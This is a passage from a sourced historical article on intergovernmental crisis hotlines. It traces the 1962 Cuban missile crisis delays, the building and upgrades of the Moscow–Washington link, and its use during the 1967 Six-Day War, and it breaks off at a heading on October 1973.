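# Crisis Hotlines Between Governments, from the 1963 Moscow–Washington Link to Channels for AI Incidents

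## What a crisis hotline is for, and the message delays of October 1962

A crisis hotline is a standing, dedicated line between named offices in two governments, meant to keep an accident or a misread move from turning into a war. The best-known one has linked Washington and Moscow since August 1963. Other pairs of governments have since set up their own, including India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and the United States and China. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence.

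Governments took up the idea of a hotline because of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October. During the six days in between, the two leaders, each able to start a nuclear war, negotiated largely through letters that were slow to arrive.

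### The letter of 26 October

On Friday 26 October Khrushchev wrote the letter that opened the way to a settlement. He suggested that if the United States promised not to attack Cuba and recalled its fleet, the question of the weapons there would "disappear". *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a volume of the State Department's official diplomatic record, traces the letter's journey, and the heading on the copy in Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) gives the last step. Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington.

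| Step | Moscow time | Washington time | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A messenger hands the letter to the US embassy in Moscow | 4:43 p.m. | 9:43 a.m. | – |
| The embassy dates its telegram, with its own translation | 7:00 p.m. | noon | 2 h 17 min |
| The first section reaches the State Department | 1:00 a.m. | 6:00 p.m. | 8 h 17 min |
| The last section reaches the State Department | 4:00 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. | 11 h 17 min |
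| The State Department passes the letter to the White House | 4:15 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |

Translation seems to have taken a little over two hours. Coding, transmission and decoding took most of the other nine, though the surviving times do not show how long each took. A phrase also arrived garbled in the passage where Khrushchev credited Kennedy with anxiety for the fate of the world, and someone had to correct it afterwards.

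Meanwhile, Kennedy's crisis committee met at 10 a.m., seventeen minutes after the messenger reached the embassy. According to the State Department minutes, Kennedy asked whether the United States could commit itself not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that it already had, by signing the UN Charter and the Rio Treaty. Nobody in the room knew that a letter asking for that assurance had just arrived at the U.S. embassy. The committee then discussed approaching Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, through the Brazilian ambassador in Cuba to try to persuade him to break with Moscow. At 5:16 p.m. the State Department cabled its UN mission detailed instructions for talks, advising it not to bargain yet over the terms of a final settlement. The first section of Khrushchev's terms arrived 44 minutes later.

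The next day a second letter from Khrushchev added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers facing contradictory letters and guessing at Moscow's intentions. A faster line would have given Washington most of a working day to answer the softer offer before the harder one appeared, though it would not have resolved the contradiction, because Khrushchev had changed his terms.

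Kennedy chose to answer the first letter and did so by cable. The heading of *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) records that his staff had also given the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and released it to the press.

Soviet diplomats had an even more basic arrangement. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned him that taking time to find a way out was very risky. Dobrynin passed the warning on in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. According to a secondary account, Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*, to get such a telegram to Moscow he had to phone Western Union, the commercial telegraph company, which sent a boy on a bicycle to collect it.

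By Sunday 28 October Khrushchev had given up on diplomatic channels. According to the State Department's *October 28, 1962*, he announced the withdrawal of the missiles on Moscow radio, and American military chiefs learned of it from the broadcast. Kennedy replied that afternoon "even though the official text has not yet reached me", as he wrote in his *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

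Radio was fast enough, but anyone could listen, so it could not have carried the most delicate part of the bargain, the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that the president could say nothing about them in public, and that only two or three other people in Washington knew. The two governments lacked a channel that was both fast and private.

### Proposals before the crisis

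Several people had already suggested a hotline. Miller dates the first unsuccessful attempt to 1958 or earlier. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy, was an early advocate and credited Peter George's thriller *Red Alert* with making officials think about the problem. Jess Gorkin, editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, pressed the idea on both presidential candidates in 1960 and on Khrushchev during a visit to the United States. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, proposed it within the department. Colleagues there objected, as did people in the American military and the Kremlin.

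Kennedy was not convinced of the need for a direct telephone line to Khrushchev either. On 23 July 1962, three months before the crisis, a reporter asked him about progress towards one. There had been none, and Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, said that communications were not the problem: "We understand each other, but we differ."

Kennedy was wrong about the communications, as the October crisis showed. In April 1963, when the Soviet government accepted an American proposal for a direct link, Time reported that some exchanges during the crisis had taken as long as seven hours. If anything, that figure understates the delay of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October. But Kennedy had a point about the differences, because faster messages would not have settled the argument over the missiles. Khrushchev spent a good part of that letter arguing that they were defensive, comparing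 them to a cannon, which defends or attacks depending on where it stands and what troops accompany it.

### Three jobs for a hotline

*Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) lists the functions that officials came to expect of the Washington–Moscow line: expressing alarm, asking for and giving explanations, affirming intentions, controlling escalation and negotiating an end to a war. These fall into three groups, and events in October 1962 illustrate each.

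One purpose of a hotline is to explain an event that might look like an attack. On the last weekend of the crisis, an American aircraft strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula, in the far north-east of the Soviet Union. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, asked whether the Soviet side could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber when "everything has been put into combat readiness". He had grounds to worry, because the United States openly kept nuclear bombers on continuous patrol. Kennedy sent his explanation on Sunday afternoon, in the letter that settled the crisis. It would have arrived far too late if the Soviet command had taken the aircraft for a bomber.

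Governments can also explain in advance. At the Friday meeting, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to fly a night reconnaissance mission over Cuba, dropping flares. He suggested telling the Cubans and the Soviets beforehand so that they would not react. Kennedy put off the night flights, but later agreements to give notice of missile tests and exercises use the same idea.

A government can also use a hotline to say what it intends to do, what it will not do, and what it would regard as going too far. American planners wrote on 25 October that the Soviets, if they wanted to avoid incidents at sea, would be "extremely anxious to determine how the US intends to enforce the quarantine". It was in both navies' interest for Soviet captains to know this. In work that Miller quotes, Schelling argued that a war stays limited only if both sides recognise the same limits, and that fighting makes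 those limits harder to discuss. The two sides may set limits tacitly, such as by leaving certain targets alone, but Schelling saw no assurance that they would find such limits in time without explicit negotiation.

A hotline's remaining job is to arrange joint action, where each side will move only if the other does. U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, proposed such a deal during the crisis, in which Moscow would hold back arms shipments while Washington did not interfere with ships. The two steps had to happen together, or one side would look as if it had given in. Ending a war is the extreme case. Schelling thought that stopping an unintended nuclear war would be harder and more important than anything a modern country had tried, and that "some kind of communication would be at the center of this process".

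Of the three uses, explanation best justifies a hotline, because it needs speed and requires little of the sender. The wartime uses are more doubtful. Taylor and Bean cite the strategist Desmond Ball, who observed in 1991 that nobody had ever tried to use the Washington–Moscow line to control escalation in a nuclear war or to end one. They add that it would almost certainly fail.

### Why words alone may not be enough

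All three jobs depend on the recipient believing the message, and in October 1962 neither leader had much reason to believe the other. Kennedy recalled in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962* that he had received "the most explicit assurances", public and private, that no offensive weapons were going to Cuba, but his aircraft had then found missiles there.

Any assurance sent in a crisis is hard to believe, because a government about to attack has every reason to send a calming message, and so does a government whose pilot is lost. If both would send the same words, the recipient cannot tell from the words which government it is dealing with. It needs some other reason to think that the particular message is true, though it does not need to trust the sender in general. Miller quotes a 2014 Chatham House report to the effect that hotlines "only work if both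 sides trust the person on the other end", which seems too strong. If it were right, hotlines would be likely to fail in a crisis, since governments turn to them when trust is at its lowest.

Checkable facts can give a government reason to believe a rival's message. In August 1962 an American U-2 spy plane had crossed into Soviet airspace near Sakhalin, and Kennedy had blamed the weather. Khrushchev wrote in October that he had accepted this "because the weather was indeed poor in that area at that time". He had not relied on Kennedy's word, since Soviet forecasters could check the weather. Kennedy's account of the Chukotka flight also included details that could be checked. He said the plane had flown from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska towards the North Pole to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, and that the pilot had made a navigational error on turning south and called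 for help on open radio. Soviet radar operators could compare that course with their own tracks, and anyone listening could have heard the call. The Soviets could not check Kennedy's further claim that the plane carried no weapons or cameras, but confirming the other details would give them some reason to believe it.

Visible actions are more convincing than messages, particularly when they are hard to fake or reverse. On 25 October the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that Soviet ships were turning back from Cuba, and concluded that Moscow was in effect already complying with U Thant's proposal, whatever it might say formally. When Khrushchev promised to dismantle the missiles, he also offered to let UN representatives verify the work. The Americans had meanwhile drafted their own standstill plan, in which UN observers at the missile sites would report "all's well" every two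 hours, day and night. A missed report would have triggered immediate American surveillance of the site, so silence would have been informative, as it rarely is on a hotline.

A record of accurate messages also helps a government to be believed, and a broken assurance can damage that record. After the August flight, Kennedy assured Khrushchev that nothing of the kind would happen again, but two months later another American plane entered Soviet airspace. Khrushchev argued that bad weather could not have brought it there unless someone had ordered it to fly nearby, and he suspected the Pentagon. Kennedy replied with regret and promised every precaution "to prevent recurrence", much as he had before. Khrushchev had already decided to settle, so it mattered little whether he believed the promise, though it might have mattered more at a more dangerous moment.

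Another objection is that speed can do harm. Leaders who reply in haste may send answers they would have softened overnight, and vagueness sometimes lets a leader back down without saying so. Miller grants both points and adds that a hotline can carry threats as easily as reassurances. Kennedy seems to have had a similar concern. Time reported that he preferred a teletype, which prints messages typed elsewhere, because he feared that a few heated words by telephone might lead to war.

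### Who sits at each end

The first hotline connected heads of government, but later ones connect many kinds of offices. The choice of office determines what the person answering knows and can promise.

A leader-to-leader line carries the most authority, because only Kennedy could promise not to invade Cuba and only Khrushchev could order the missiles home. But it bypasses most of the government, including the people who would know whether a message is accurate. Miller considers it a tool for managing a crisis that is already grave.

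Military-to-military lines connect defence ministries, commanders or headquarters. They are meant to let the two sides deal with a collision or a stray aircraft without involving their presidents. If his superiors had allowed it, an American duty officer with a direct line to a Soviet counterpart could have reported the lost plane over Chukotka while it was still in the air, but he would not have had the authority to promise anything about Cuba.

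Notification centres are permanently staffed offices that exchange notices of defined events, such as missile launches, usually in a set format. The main example is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Their work is mostly routine, which helps their credibility, because staff who exchange accurate notices in ordinary weeks build the kind of record of accuracy that Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked. A leaders' line that goes unused for years between emergencies cannot build one in the same way.

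## How the Moscow–Washington link was built and how it works

Both governments had proposed a direct line before the missile crisis, each as part of a plan for general disarmament. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty, and in July the Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft. The disarmament talks stalled, which held up the line as well. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis ended, American diplomats proposed the line again, this time as a measure the two sides could adopt separately.

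Miller writes that the Soviet acceptance in April 1963 surprised Washington. The two delegations then met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June to settle the details, according to Thacher's *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (1990). They were already in Geneva for the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, an international arms control forum. Charles Stelle signed the agreement for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union.

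### What the two sides promised

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) committed each government to look after the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. An annex covered circuits, equipment and costs. The Soviet Union would pay for the cable circuit from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States would pay for the Washington–London section, and they would split the cost of the London–Helsinki section.

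The link was "for use in time of emergency", but the negotiators did not define an emergency or require either leader to send or answer messages. The American side had argued in its December paper that listing the situations in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. It gave only one example, a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

That vagueness is defensible. Nobody in 1963 could have listed the emergencies of the next thirty years, and a list would have invited arguments about whether an event was on it. But if neither side has promised to report anything in particular, neither can conclude much from the other's silence. The two governments did name some events in 1971, in a separate agreement on nuclear accidents.

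### Cable, radio and two alphabets

The main circuit was a telegraph line about 4,800 miles long, leased from commercial operators. It ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, crossing the ocean on the first transatlantic telephone cable. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' own service messages and was the backup if the cable failed. Both circuits could carry traffic in both directions at once.

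Each leader would write in his own language, so each capital needed machines for both alphabets. In July 1963 the Americans flew four sets of Latin-alphabet teleprinters to Moscow on the diplomat Averell Harriman's plane, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history. Four sets of Cyrillic machines, made in East Germany, reached Washington in August. Neither side charged the other for the machines.

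The link opened on 30 August 1963. Washington's first message was a typist's exercise that tests the letters and numerals, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890". Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun. A Soviet diplomat reportedly asked the American secretary of state afterwards what the fox sentence meant.

### How the encryption worked

The messages had to be encrypted because the cable ran through four other countries and anyone could pick up the radio signal. Neither government wanted to show the other its ciphers or reveal how much it knew about the other's equipment, so they chose a commercially available Norwegian encryption machine, the ETCRRM II, which cost about $1,000. The United States supplied the machines for the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union paid for them.

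The machine used a method called one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each letter by five binary digits, which appear on paper tape as holes or blanks. The cipher machine reads a second tape of random digits, the key, alongside the message. It compares them digit by digit, sending 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. In the standard international code the letter A is 11000. If the next five digits of the key are 01101, the machine sends 10101. The receiving machine has an identical copy of the key tape. It compares 10101 with 01101 in the same way to get 11000, and the teleprinter prints A.

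An eavesdropper who intercepts 10101 learns nothing from it. If the key had been 00110, the same five digits would have stood for B, and other keys would make them stand for any other letter. Every message of the same length fits the intercepted signal equally well, so even unlimited computing power does not help an eavesdropper who lacks the tape. This holds only if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never used twice. Staff therefore destroyed each tape after use.

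Secrecy depended entirely on the tape, so either government could take the machine apart without learning anything about the other's own codes. The Soviets insisted on producing their own keys, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, and each side made the tapes for the messages it sent. Couriers took copies to its embassy in the other capital, and the embassy passed them to the terminal there. The tapes also gave the recipient some assurance of who had sent a message, because one sent without the matching tape would have come out as gibberish. Every transmission used up tape, so the couriers had to keep delivering more.

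### Terminals, staff and test messages

The main American terminal is in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. A reserve terminal is inside Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's backup site. The White House originally had no terminal. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, found this out only in June 1967, when the first Soviet message arrived, nearly four years after the link opened. He ordered a quick connection to the White House, which later got its own terminal that can lock out the others.

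Less is known about the Moscow end. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev once told American journalists that the terminal was in the Communist Party headquarters, across Red Square from the Kremlin, where many people had assumed it was. Civilians ran it, whereas the Pentagon terminal had a military crew of six two-person teams working eight-hour shifts. One member of each team was an officer with the title of Presidential Translator, and the other looked after the equipment.

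The staff spent most of their time testing the link. Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, or more than 4,000 a year from each side. The texts were nonpolitical poems, stories and passages on nature, music or art. The Americans used Shakespeare and Mark Twain but avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia. With a test due every hour, the staff would soon notice a broken circuit. The tests also kept them in practice with the equipment and the other side's language.

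### The path of a message

A message from Moscow to Washington on the original equipment went through these steps:

1. The Soviet leader approved a text in Russian. Operators typed it on a Cyrillic teleprinter, and the cipher machine combined it with the key tape.
2. The coded signal crossed Europe and the Atlantic. A machine in the Pentagon removed the key and a Cyrillic teleprinter printed the Russian.
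3. The Pentagon crew locked the doors of the terminal room. From then on they answered directly to the president, and no longer to the officer in charge of the command center.
4. The duty translator read the text and judged its urgency. If it could not wait, he telephoned the president on a secure line and translated aloud. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation to the White House.
5. He and State Department translators then prepared an official version.

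In the other direction, operators could send only what the president had explicitly approved. A 1985 directive also required two people at every American terminal, so that nobody could send a message by mistake.

The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, about 3,000 words long, would have arrived in roughly 45 minutes instead of the more than eleven hours it took. It would still have needed translating, but the translator could have started on the first lines while the rest was printing and telephoned the gist.

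The recipient of a hotline message always translates it from the sender's exact words. This preserves nuances, and no leader has to rely on a rival's interpreter, but the sender never sees the translation the other leader reads.

### Text or voice

Many people had wanted a telephone. In 1960 Jess Gorkin asked in an open letter in *Parade* for a line open day and night, "with standby interpreters", and inside the government Thomas Schelling proposed direct dialling. Besides Kennedy's worry about heated words, Thacher gives several reasons why the planners chose text. Spontaneous speech between people with no common language is easy to misunderstand, and nobody can take it back. A written message leaves both sides with a record and gives the recipient time to translate it properly and consult advisers, whereas a caller is waiting on the line for some kind of answer.

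Technology was also an obstacle, because engineers in the early 1960s could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government. Better methods appeared in the mid-1970s, but they were national secrets that neither side could share with the other.

The main argument for a voice link is that talking is faster. Suppose one side has launched a missile by accident and has to explain this before it lands, perhaps within half an hour. The other side will ask how many missiles were launched, from where, and at what targets. Two people on a telephone can settle those questions in a minute or two. Thacher doubted that a teleprinter could carry much more than a prepared message in such a case. He also thought that only personal contact, by voice or video, could build lasting trust.

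The telephone loses some of this advantage when the leaders need interpreters, who double the length of every exchange and convey less of the speaker's tone. Text is also much better for bargaining. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba depended on its exact wording, and neither leader would have wanted to improvise it. Text was the right choice for the first link, and almost the only one because of the state of voice encryption at the time.

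Governments later added telephones alongside the written links. Washington and Moscow agreed on a separate Direct Voice Link in 1990, though officials usually schedule calls on it in advance so that interpreters can attend. Britain, which had copied the teleprinter system in 1967, agreed with Russia in 1992 to add secure telephone links. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text as *Agreement on the Establishment of Direct Secure Telephone Links* (1993).

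### The red telephone

The hotline has never been a telephone, though it is often pictured as a red one. The idea that it is a telephone comes largely from films, above all *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* (both 1964), in which an American president phones his Soviet counterpart to stop a nuclear war. The White House and the armed forces did have red telephones, but these belonged to a domestic network connecting the president with American military commanders.

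Official sources have reinforced the myth of the red telephone. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta displays a red telephone with a placard claiming that it served the hotline, which Crypto Museum says is wrong. In 2010 President Barack Obama joked that Twitter might let him and the Russian president throw away "those red phones". Some writers also concluded that the link had acquired a telephone because the 1971 agreement called for "telephone band-width circuits", but the phrase refers only to the capacity of the circuits, which still carried telegraph signals.

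### Cut cables, then satellites

The cable was the weak point of the first system. In April 1965 a Danish bulldozer driver reportedly cut it during roadworks west of Copenhagen, and the next month a fire in a manhole in Rosedale, Maryland, knocked out one of the circuits. Thacher also cites press reports that a Finnish farmer ploughed through the line, a Soviet freighter severed it by running aground in Denmark, and a thief stole 20 feet of it without knowing what it was. According to TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line*, static and odd weather sometimes put the radio link out of action too, though never when either government had something urgent to send.

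None of these breaks did any harm, which IEEE-USA InSight credits to the frequent tests and the radio backup. Luck also helped, since the same accidents would have been alarming during a crisis, when a government whose hotline went dead would have to wonder whether the other side had cut it.

The remedy came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, negotiations on nuclear arsenals that began in 1969. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the commercial Intelsat system and the other through Soviet Molniya satellites. Neither circuit depended on a cable through other countries, and if one failed, the other would still work. The Americans built a ground station for the Soviet satellites at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the Soviets built two for Intelsat.

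The satellites took over on 16 January 1978, more than six years later, after almost four years of testing. Engineers then shut down the Tangier radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup. Thacher puts the new system's reliability at 99.9 percent. If that is the share of time the system works, it fails for nearly nine hours a year.

### Fax and e-mail

The satellites did not make the link faster, because the teleprinters at each end still ran at 66 words a minute. In 1983 the Pentagon, at the request of Congress, studied ways to improve the link, and in May President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines. Negotiators met in Moscow and Washington over the following year and signed the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) on 17 July. A page of text that had taken four or five minutes by teleprinter took well under one by fax. Leaders could also send maps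 and charts, which help when they need to establish where a ship or an aircraft has been.

The encryption seems to have still used a random one-time key, stored on floppy disks instead of paper tape. The fax machines were in place by the summer of 1985, and the operators ran them alongside the teleprinters until they switched the teleprinters off in 1988.

Reagan had also proposed a separate line between the two militaries and faster links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital. The Soviets would not discuss either. Thacher reports two explanations from the time: the Soviets disliked the idea of a military-to-military line, and they did not want to appear to be easing tensions while the United States was deploying new medium-range missiles.

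On 1 January 2008 the link became a dedicated computer network. The leaders' messages now go by e-mail, and the operators use a chat program to coordinate. The traffic runs over the two satellite routes and a fibre-optic cable, which replaced the old backup line. *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Agreement with Russia* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith) lists a further agreement, from October 2008, on a "direct secure communications system". That system covers both the written hotline and the voice link, and the two governments later added video. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held the first video call on it on 7 December 2021.

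Through all these changes, the link was never built to survive a nuclear war. Miller quotes Ball (1991), who wrote in *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington* that it "is not designed to survive or function in a war environment". It is vulnerable because its main terminals are in the two capitals and its satellite dishes stand in the open at known places. A year before Ball, Thacher had suggested satellites in orbits too high for existing weapons to reach, a network of dispersed radios, and protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The later upgrades instead made the link faster and more reliable in peacetime.

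### The link today

Miller wrote in 2020 that the hotline had operated continuously since 1963. Its condition since then is harder to establish. In November 2024, the day after Ukraine first fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov answered a question about the hotline, and news outlets reported his answer in two ways. The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024), which carried the text of the Russian news agency TASS, reports that he was asked whether the 1963 hotline was still active. He said no and explained that the presidents now had a special protected channel with video, though they had not used it lately. StratNews Global's *Kremlin Says Russia-U.S. Hotline For Crisis Not In Use* reports his "No" as an answer about the newer channel.

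Neither version shows that anyone has disconnected the link. "Not in use" could mean that the line no longer works, or only that no president has sent a message over it recently. The old hotline and the new channel are also hard to distinguish, because both have belonged to one system since 2008. In a 2013 statement reproduced by the Atlantic Council, the White House called the whole system the "hotline" and said that both governments maintained it. Peskov may have been contrasting two parts of the same system. If operators still exchange poems in the hourly tests, the line works whether or not the presidents use it, but Peskov did not mention the tests.

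The Russian and American presidents ordinarily talk by telephone. According to RT's *В Кремле заверили, что разговор Путина и Трампа быстро согласуют* (2026), the Kremlin said in October 2026 that it would quickly arrange a call between Putin and Donald Trump if Washington asked for one.

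## How Washington and Moscow used the link, 1963 to 1991

For almost four years the link carried little except tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record, the first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to President Lyndon Johnson. Israel had attacked Egypt that morning, starting the Six-Day War. Popular lists of the link's uses often begin earlier, with Kennedy's assassination in November 1963.

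Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, and Washington supported Israel. In mid-May the Soviet government passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt then expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Neither leader used the hotline in the three weeks before the war. They exchanged letters through their embassies on 27 and 28 May, but Kosygin did not answer Johnson's appeal for parallel action. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) criticizes the Soviet leaders for not using the line before the war began, when it might have done the most good.

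### The first exchange

At 7:57 a.m. Washington time on 5 June, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson by telephone that Kosygin wanted to speak to him on the hotline, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. Johnson said he would be in the White House Situation Room in 15 to 20 minutes. Kosygin had expected Johnson to be at the machine and asked several times whether the president was at the other end (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*).

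Kosygin's message called for an end to the fighting and urged Johnson to "exert appropriate influence" on Israel. Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. Operators sent it at 8:57 and Moscow received it two minutes later, according to the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. In the reply, Johnson welcomed Kosygin's message and said the United States was working in the UN Security Council for a ceasefire.

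Simon and Simon argue in their 2017 article that Kosygin's message could have gone through an embassy and arrived a few hours later with no loss. They suspect that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, had prepared it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the hotline equipment beforehand and remarked that he might need it soon. His message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, and it did not address a message that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already sent to the Soviet foreign minister. But this evidence is circumstantial. A committee writing in a hurry could easily have produced something just as vague, and Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not have known how the battle was going.

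By the time the war ended on 10 June, the link had carried 20 messages. The two leaders exchanged 19 of them, and American officials sent the other, a copy of Rusk's telegram, on the first morning. Messages averaged 99 words from Moscow and 167 from Washington. Moscow began every exchange except one.

### From sending to reading

Operators and staff noted the times on copies of the messages. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the times for a message of 8 June, and the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* has the times for 10 June. All are morning times in Washington.

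| Kosygin's message | Sent | Received at the Pentagon | Translated at sight | Reached Johnson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 9:48 | 10:15 | 10:28 | 10:31 | 43 min |
| 10 June, first | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:00 | 9:05 | 17 min |
| 10 June, second | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:00 | 10:05 | 21 min |
| 10 June, third | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:40 | 11:43 | 12 min |

All four were far quicker than Khrushchev's letter of October 1962. Rough translations helped, since the official translation of the 8 June message was ready only at 12:35 p.m., two hours after Johnson had read the rough one.

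With transmission this fast, most of the delay now came from deciding what to say. On 10 June Johnson took 25, 45 and 11 minutes to approve his three replies, and operators needed another four to nine minutes to start sending each one.

The link was also faster than the governments using it. On 6 June the Politburo settled its negotiating position in the small hours, but Kosygin's message did not go out for roughly another ten hours, and it reached Johnson at dawn. Johnson answered about five hours later, too late to affect the talks at the UN. The American ambassador there was already meeting his Soviet counterpart, and told him what the answer contained. Soviet diplomatic communications were so slow that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. That evening Kosygin told Johnson over the hotline that Moscow accepted a simple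 ceasefire resolution, 45 minutes after the Soviet ambassador had confirmed this.

### Explaining where the aircraft were

Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. When American diplomats complained in Moscow, a deputy foreign minister told them only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy.

On 6 June, Johnson raised the matter himself. In the Office of the Historian's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he says he was "puzzled" by the Soviet press and radio and points out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow could test this claim because it had its own ships in the Mediterranean. The Soviet government asked their crews whether American planes had taken part, the crews reported that none had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Kosygin told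 the Egyptian ambassador that Soviet intelligence had seen nothing unusual and that Johnson had personally given his word.

Kosygin had never believed the charge, so Johnson did not have to persuade him it was false. Johnson's complaint did lead to an inquiry, which the diplomats' complaint had not. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson the result, and American officials kept trying to rebut a story that Moscow had already dropped.

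On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, killing 34 of the crew. The carrier *Saratoga* sent aircraft towards the damaged ship. Soviet or Egyptian observers could easily have mistaken these flights towards the Egyptian coast for the American intervention that Egypt had been alleging all week.

This was the only exchange of the war that Johnson started. He told Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft, and said that "investigation is the sole purpose" of the flight. Kosygin, who first learned of the attack from this message, passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. American officials later recalled that the message had made "a big impression on the Russians".

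Of the known messages on the link, this one comes closest to what the link's advocates had in mind. Johnson was explaining an ambiguous military movement as it happened, he asked only that Moscow pass the word on, and Soviet ships could watch what the planes did. It is harder to judge how much difference the link made, because Johnson's officials also informed the Soviets through the embassies in both capitals. The hotline may have saved an hour or less, but it did put the explanation directly in front of the man who could pass it to Cairo.

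### The threat over Syria

By the morning of 10 June Israel had accepted a ceasefire, but its troops were still advancing through Syria's Golan Heights, and the Soviet leaders feared for Damascus. They broke off relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin warned Johnson that "a very crucial moment" had arrived. If Israel did not stop, the Soviet Union might take "an independent decision", which could lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". He added that the Soviet response might include military action, and ended by asking for Johnson's views.

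Johnson replied without a threat, saying that the United States was pressing Israel and that Israel seemed to be complying. He also ordered the US Sixth Fleet to sail towards the fighting, and McNamara telephoned the instructions. Johnson did not mention the fleet's movement on the hotline, presumably expecting the Soviet navy to notice it.

In his second message, Kosygin made no further threat but disputed the claim that Israel was stopping. Moscow sent it five minutes after Washington sent Johnson's reply, so if the clocks were right, Moscow had very little time to deliberate. Johnson then asked for help reaching the Syrian government, because the United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus. Kosygin answered that "we have just communicated with Damascus". The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and by the end the fighting was dying down.

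The fleet's turn probably does not explain why Kosygin dropped his threat. He had dropped it by 9:44, and ships that turned after he made it could hardly have gone far by then. In the published record, the formal telegram confirming McNamara's orders appears between messages of 10:58 and 11:31. Simon and Simon, following the historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, also say that the order went out too late to influence Moscow.

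Johnson's messages did not stop the war either. Israel halted once it held the Golan Heights and had come under American pressure. The messages probably gave Kosygin a reason to wait, and events soon confirmed what Johnson had told him. The hotline was built to calm crises, but it also served well for delivering the Soviet ultimatum, which may have worked too, by giving Washington more reason to press Israel.

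The link's speed also had a drawback, because leaders could finish an exchange before their officials had gathered useful information. On the same day, a KGB officer, Boris Sedov, had instructions to sound out Raymond Garthoff of the State Department over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time the two men ate. If that morning's exchange had gone badly, the Politburo would have had to act without the information Sedov was sent to get.

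Early accounts focused mainly on the threat. JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-Day War* describes a magazine article claiming that the Soviets had nearly said they would risk nuclear war. The article also reported a gap in the messages until 10 June, which would leave out the *Liberty* exchange.

### October 1973: which messages went over the link

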